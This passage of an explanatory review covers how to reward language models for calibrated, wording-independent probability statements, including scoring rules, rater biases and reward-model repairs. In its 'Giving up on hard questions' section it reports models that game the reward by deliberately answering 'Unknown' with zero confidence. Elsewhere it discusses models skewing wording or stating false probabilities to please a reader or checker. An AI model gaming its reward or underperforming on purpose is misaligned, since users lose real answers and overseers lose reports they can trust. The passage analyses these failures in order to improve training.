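Swapping success and failure leaves the skew formula unchanged, so a model that always overstates the chance of failure gets the same score as one that always overstates the chance of success. The paper's opening example is a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Most people would call that optimistic, but its skew is −15, which the paper defines as pessimistic. GPT-5.4-mini averaged more than 50% for both success and failure. The more natural reading is that it overstates whichever outcome it is asked about.

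A level rater would teach a model to do the same, and with k = 0.1 the total would be 110%, like GPT-5.4's. But Cho and Koshiyama's next comparison suggests that feedback is only part of the explanation.

A comparison of 11 models covered each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a chat assistant and often includes RLHF. The totals rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models, some of which had started well above 100%. Of the remaining two models, from other families, one rose and one fell. Post-training clearly affects how much probability a model gives to a named outcome, but if the main influence were a level effect, with raters favoring high numbers, the totals should have risen in every family. Post-training also includes much besides human ratings, so these comparisons can't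 isolate what raters contributed.

When a scenario stated the relevant rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model's answers added up to exactly 100%, so the models could do the arithmetic. Their answers were inconsistent only when they had to estimate the probability themselves. Warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic lowered its average estimate by 3.6 points, which removed only part of the excess.

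A more direct way to study feedback is to build the bias into the reward. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded a small Qwen model for agreeing with wrong answers and added a bonus for confident language. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 9.7 to 10.3 percentage points, which was not a significant change. But Sahoo measured the probabilities the model assigned internally to multiple-choice options, so the model's written statements could have become more confident without affecting that measure.

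### "Likely" and "unlikely"

For verbal statements, a judge's preferences depend on the probability it attaches to each word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* compares 19 models' numerical readings of 11 expressions with averages pooled from 20 studies of people. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their values would add up to 100. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* gives these results, here converted into totals:

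| Pair | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| impossible + certain | 98 | 99.9 |
| very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 |
| unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 |
| improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 |

Because the total for people is 85, "B is unlikely" implies a chance for A that is 15 points higher than "A is likely" does when only A or B can win. If A wins, people therefore have a good reason to rate "B is unlikely" as the better forecast, which is the opposite of the congruency effect. For the models, the difference is only about 4 points. People and an AI judge could therefore rank the two statements differently without either being biased, because they attach different numbers to the words.

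Apart from fixed points such as "certain", the models gave most expressions higher values than people did. The difference was about two points larger for negative words like "unlikely" than for positive ones like "likely", but this was only borderline statistically significant and disappeared when the models had to explain their answers. The paper treats it as suggestive. If this larger difference is real, a model that calls a side effect "unlikely" may convey a lower risk to the reader than it would state as a number.

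Some models also use the words inconsistently. The researchers gave each model a number, asked for a word that matched it, and then asked in a new conversation what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time. If such a model were used as a judge, it could score "A is likely" and "B is unlikely" differently for no systematic reason. Anyone testing AI judges on verbal statements would first need to check that they use the words consistently.

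## How can calibration be rewarded whatever the wording?

Developers who want honest probabilities from a model can avoid biased ratings by computing a score from the stated probability and the outcome, instead of asking raters about calibration. Or they can keep the ratings but change how they collect them and how the reward model learns from them. Several teams have trained language models with computed scores, though apparently none has tested those models on complementary statements. The changes to rating collection and reward model training are mostly untried.

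### Computing the score

A program can score a probability statement in three steps:

1. Find the stated probability and the outcome it refers to.
2. Convert it into the probability of one outcome, fixed in advance.
3. Apply a proper scoring rule to the converted number.

If each statement is converted to the probability of one fixed outcome before scoring, such as team A winning, "a 70% chance that A wins" and "a 30% chance that B wins" both become 0.7 and must get the same score. The plain Brier score would treat them equally even without the conversion, but some other proper scoring rules would favour one wording.

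With an open question, the model chooses the answer, so the developer can't name the outcome in advance. Instead, the developer can use "the model's answer is right" as the fixed outcome. "It's Canberra, and there's a 70% chance that's right" and "It's Canberra, but there's a 30% chance that's wrong" then both give that outcome a probability of 0.7.

Damani and colleagues avoid the first two steps by having the model write its confidence in a separate field, as a number between 0 and 1. Before that, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, and an analysis of how sure it should be. A program checks the answer and gives the reward described earlier, correctness minus the Brier score. At 70% confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 0.91 and a wrong one gets −0.49. The training algorithm samples several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

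The bonus is for the answer, whatever the wording. If the model could write its confidence as either "70% right" or "30% wrong", both would convert to the same number and earn the same reward.

The table compares this reward with one for correctness alone. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and Damani and colleagues removed some of those paragraphs.

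| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | with Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

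On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had 100% confidence in every answer. Prompting it to analyse its uncertainty lowered the error only to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On unfamiliar tasks, however, its confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points.

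### Giving up on hard questions

A smaller bonus for correctness can teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed this by training small models with different formulas. These are the accuracies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on another version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed:

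| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus the log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty has the same effect as halving the bonus, so an absurd answer with 0% confidence earns more whenever the best guess has less than a 50% chance of being right. The log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. With that score, giving up in this way earns more whenever the best guess has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Some trained models did this, replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

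The formula doesn't predict how often this will happen. The doubled penalty barely reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it almost to zero on another. A model that has to forecast a fixed event, such as whether A will win, can't substitute an easier claim, so the plain Brier score is enough.

Tan and colleagues also compared proper rules whose penalties are lopsided. Some penalize a slightly overconfident number more than an equally underconfident one, and others penalize it less. Honesty is still the best strategy under all of them, but trained models usually erred in the direction with the smaller penalty. Lopsided rules make the conversion to a fixed outcome essential, because a model that understates A's chances overstates B's. A rule that encourages caution about A would have the opposite effect if the model could name B instead.

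### Numbers that a model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence numbers a model produces, so a model that nearly always gives 95% has few chances to learn that 40% would have scored better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports on answers sampled from three models before this kind of training. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers had high confidence too.

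The problem persisted when they trained an eight-billion-parameter model with the reward from Damani and colleagues. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of training on examples before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence. The target is halfway between the share of the 50 answers that were right and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 60% were right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones get 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. The training set has the same number of examples for each target. The model learns confidence from all the examples but learns reasoning only from those with right answers.

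Adding this step lowered the average calibration error from 14.5 to 8.6 percentage points on eight mathematics tests, and from 31.2 to 18.2 on eight tests of other kinds. Accuracy rose slightly. The step also improved average calibration with each of four other reinforcement-learning methods. Confidence stated in hundredths worked better than the labels "low", "medium" and "high", which left errors of 15.9 and 20.3 points even with CalibSFT.

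A reward that scores "there's a 70% chance that's right" and "there's a 30% chance that's wrong" equally preserves whichever wording the model already favours. If the model never uses the second wording, it is never rewarded for it, and the equal scores do nothing to encourage it.

### Why absolute error fails

Sahoo proposed a simpler penalty without testing it, namely the absolute gap between the model's confidence in its chosen answer and the result. This penalty is lowest when the confidence equals the result, as Sahoo points out, but the model doesn't know the result. If it believes it is right with probability q and reports p, it expects a penalty of

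q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)

For any given q, this is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at one end. The model does best to report 100% if q is above one half and 0% if q is below one half.

A penalty can treat different wordings equally and still reward exaggeration, as absolute error does. It penalises complementary statements equally, since |(1 − p) − (1 − z)| = |p − z|, where p is the stated probability that the answer is right, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. But it creates the same incentive to exaggerate as the straight-line rater's reward, because the two rewards differ by a term that depends only on the result.

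An absolute difference can still work when the target isn't a single result. DCPO, one of the methods Wang and colleagues tested, compares the model's confidence with a smoothed measure of its accuracy. Tan and colleagues note that DCPO is not proper, but its calibration error on the mathematics tests was 12.2 points, lower than the 14.5 for the Brier reward. The smoothing may explain this, because under absolute error the best confidence to report is the median of the possible targets. For one right-or-wrong result the median is 0 or 1, but for an average over many attempts it is close to the true success rate.

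*SanSi* (2026) describes another reward that looks linear but doesn't have this flaw. A decision model gives each option a probability and draws its answer from those probabilities. It receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability it gave to the answer it drew. On average over the draws, training moves the probabilities in the direction that lowers the Brier score. In three runs, the calibration error was between 0.064 and 0.093, lower each time than after ordinary training on the correct answers. The averaging depends on drawing answers in proportion to the stated probabilities, which a language model doesn't do when it writes a number in a sentence.

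### Scoring the reader's forecast

A long answer makes many claims, and its tone and detail also affect how sure it sounds. Two methods from 2024 therefore reward a model based on what a reader concludes from the answer.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models*, trained a Llama 2 model to write paragraphs containing statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance". They first had it imitate summaries of many of its own paragraphs, which stated the more frequent claims with more confidence. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with an artificial reader. One part lists the answers a paragraph offers to a related question, and another gives each answer a probability. The reward is the log score of that forecast, with penalties if the probabilities don't add up to 100% or the model drifts too far from its starting point.

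The researchers told human readers to ignore their own knowledge and make forecasts from the paragraphs. Their forecasts were much better calibrated with these paragraphs than with those of a model trained for factual accuracy, and their answers were about as accurate with either. Calibration also improved in biographies, which the model hadn't been trained on, although another language model read those instead of people.

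The congruency effect can't affect this reward, because the reader makes a forecast before learning the outcome and a formula then scores the forecast. But the reader could still misinterpret one of the wordings. Suppose it takes "a 70% chance it's Canberra" at face value but interprets "a 30% chance it isn't" as only a 60% chance of Canberra. A model that assigns Canberra a 70% probability then receives an average reward of −0.61 with the first wording and −0.63 with the second, so training favors the first. The model could also write "a 20% chance it isn't" if that led this reader to forecast 70%, but the statement would be false and would mislead anyone who took it literally. Band and colleagues did not test complementary statements.

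In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) train a speaker model using a simulated listener that accepts or rejects its answers. The speaker answers each trivia question ten times, and the listener reads the responses with the answers blanked out. The listener gives a probability of accepting each response, and anything above the median of 0.66 counts as acceptance. Training most favours right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects, followed by right answers that it rejects, and then wrong answers that it accepts.

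In one test, five annotators who didn't know the answers accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained model, compared with 32 from the original. They accepted about the same number of right answers from each (30 from the trained model and 31 from the original). On a larger set of questions, the trained model gave no answer 25% of the time, compared with 1% before training.

The listener's bias affects this method more directly. If the listener accepts "70% likely to be right" but rejects "30% likely to be wrong", the model learns to use the first phrase for answers it is confident in and the second for answers it is not. That would help this listener, but the two phrases would no longer mean the same thing. The cut-off also discards most of the information in the listener's probability. It treats a listener who is 70% convinced the same as one who is 99% convinced, so training does little to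 teach the model to distinguish between those levels.

Most of the newer methods that Tan and colleagues review score the stated numbers directly. One attaches a confidence to every sentence of a long answer and rewards that confidence according to whether the sentence is factually correct. Scoring the numbers directly removes the reader's bias, but it also removes any check on what the tone conveys.

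### Repairing the ratings

Developers who compute a calibration score may still need raters to judge whether an answer is helpful, and those raters see its uncertainty statement. The computed score can reduce the effect of their bias toward high numbers, but not of their bias toward one wording. Suppose the total reward is the rating minus w times the Brier score, and the rating includes a congruency bonus of c when the outcome named in the statement occurs. If the likelier outcome has probability q, naming it earns c(2q − 1) more on average than naming the other outcome, however large w is, because the Brier term is the same for both wordings. If the rating also includes a bonus of k times the stated probability, the expected reward is highest when that probability is overstated by k/(2w), so a tenfold increase in w makes the exaggeration ten times smaller.

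The developer can rewrite every statement in the same direction before raters see it. If both answers in a pair give the chance that A wins, both or neither will be congruent, so a fixed bonus for congruence can't favour one of them. A preference for high numbers would remain. The developer would also have to rewrite the answers that the reward model scores later, because their wordings might otherwise be absent from its training data.

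Another repair is to choose the named outcome at random. The table shows the average of the ratings for the two wordings, where p is the probability given to a fixed outcome and Y is 1 if that outcome happens:

| Rater | Average rating over both wordings | Probability it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Congruency | −(p − Y)² + c/2 | the honest one |
| Level | −(p − Y)² + k/2 | the honest one |
| Straight-line | (2p − 1)(2Y − 1)/2 | 0% or 100% |

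Randomizing the wording cancels the first two biases because each wording gains what the other loses. It doesn't help with the straight-line rater, who rewards exaggeration in both directions. In Yeung's student vote, the 70% forecast's average rating across the two wordings was 4.8 when the proposition passed and 3.3 when it failed. The average distinguishes a good forecast from a poor one, whereas the ratings of "30% fail" alone did not.

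Randomizing the wording only works if the reward model's input doesn't reveal which wording the raters saw. Otherwise the model can learn that statements naming the likelier outcome get better ratings, and randomized data would make that pattern especially clear. A developer could show raters randomly chosen wordings, then convert every statement to one form for the reward model. When raters choose between two answers, both answers should name the same outcome, picked at random for each pair. Nobody appears to have collected training data this way.

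Developers could also show raters both versions. Doing so only narrowed the gap in Yeung's last experiment, but raters might do better if they saw "70% A, 30% B" from the start. Zhang and colleagues found that giving both probabilities removed most of the wording effect on language models' advice, so the approach may work better for AI judges than for people.

Training the raters seems less promising. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites earlier findings that people's own forecasts don't become better calibrated when they learn the outcomes or receive proper scores. But judging someone else's forecast is a different task, and raters might find it easier to learn.

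### Repairing the reward model

A developer can also leave the ratings alone and train the reward model to give complementary statements equal scores. A program would rewrite each uncertainty statement in the other direction, and the training loss would become

preference loss + λ(r₁ − r₂)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two versions and λ sets how heavily a difference counts.

In the earlier calculation from Yeung's analyst experiment, training on the pooled choices multiplied the odds of naming the likelier outcome by 13. With λ = 1 and one penalty term for each choice, the multiplier falls to 1.3. Another option is to score both versions of a statement and use the average as the reward for either. This removes the gap in scores completely but requires running the reward model twice.

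No published experiment seems to have applied either method to complementary probability statements, but researchers have built similar rewards for AI judges. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), a judge compares the same options in two orders. It gains a point if its verdicts agree and loses one if they differ, and it also earns a reward for the correct verdict. The reward for correctness is important because a judge could otherwise score well by making the same mistake twice.

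*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) addresses judge models whose overall verdict on a set of rules may contradict their verdicts on the individual rules. The reward compares the overall verdict with the individual verdicts the model gave before training. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing those individual verdicts to match the overall one. A reward model for forecasts could satisfy the pair penalty by giving every statement the same score, so it would also need a fixed reference, such as resolved questions.

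Fein and colleagues' method of reducing the hedging penalty inside a reward model might also reduce the bias caused by which outcome a statement names, but apparently nobody has tried this.

### When there is nothing to score

A computed score requires a known outcome, which many claims never have. If a model says there is a 70% chance that someone would be happier in a new job, and the person stays in their current one, nobody will find out whether they would have been happier. Forecasts for 2050 resolve too late to be useful in training. Sahoo notes that the correct answer is usually unavailable for open-ended text, and suggests checking whether a model agrees with itself or with other models. However, rewarding agreement can also reward mistakes that the answers share.

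Even when an answer exists, the checker may misgrade the model's response. Damani and colleagues' checker required an exact match on HotpotQA, so it could mark a right answer wrong for using different words. A model therefore learns the probability that the checker will accept its answer. If the checker rejected one right answer in ten at random, the model would score best by stating 90% confidence in an answer that was certainly right.

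Extracting probabilities from prose can reintroduce the bias that the developer removed from the ratings. A program that misses the "isn't" in "a 30% chance it isn't Canberra" turns a 70% forecast into a 30% one. If this happened one time in ten, a model that believed 70% would lose 0.016 on average by using that wording. With a drift penalty of 0.1, its odds of using the other wording would rise by a factor of about 1.2. For a belief of 90%, the factor would be about 1.9.

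Separate fields avoid this problem, but a model might then write 0.7 in the confidence field and "It's definitely Canberra" in the answer. A program also has to assign a number to each verbal phrase. When Band and colleagues evaluated the biographies, they used a language model to do this, giving it a short list of phrases and the average numbers people attach to them. Individual readers may attach different numbers.

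A neutral score also doesn't determine which wording would serve the user best. "90% likely safe" and "a 10% chance of a dangerous interaction" get the same Brier score, so the developer needs a separate rule for wording, such as naming any serious danger and giving both numbers.

### When a miscalibrated display teaches better

Calibrated forecasts don't necessarily make users better calibrated. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised first with the correct answers, then with predictions from an AI that was right about 94% of the time, and finally took a test without either.

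One group of participants saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, which matched the model's accuracy and so were usually close to 0% or 100%. A third group saw only the predicted category. The first group's own calibration error fell by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups' errors hardly changed.

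The novices classified only about 70% of cells correctly at the start, but nearly half their answers were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. The cautious AI showed them a level of confidence that better suited their ability. Their ability to tell the cells apart improved no more than the other groups' did, so they seem to have become less sure in general without learning which cells were harder.

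The result doesn't show that models should understate their confidence when people rely on their forecasts. The experiment measured how well people judged after the AI was removed, in a single session with one task and one AI. It also didn't test direction, since every probability was the probability that the cell was a blast.

A reward for helping a model's readers could conflict with a reward for the model's own calibration. If readers tend to make overconfident forecasts from the model's forecasts, a method that scores the readers' forecasts, like that of Band and colleagues, could teach the model to understate its confidence. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* rejects doing this covertly. It proposes keeping the calibrated probability available and labeling any version altered for teaching.
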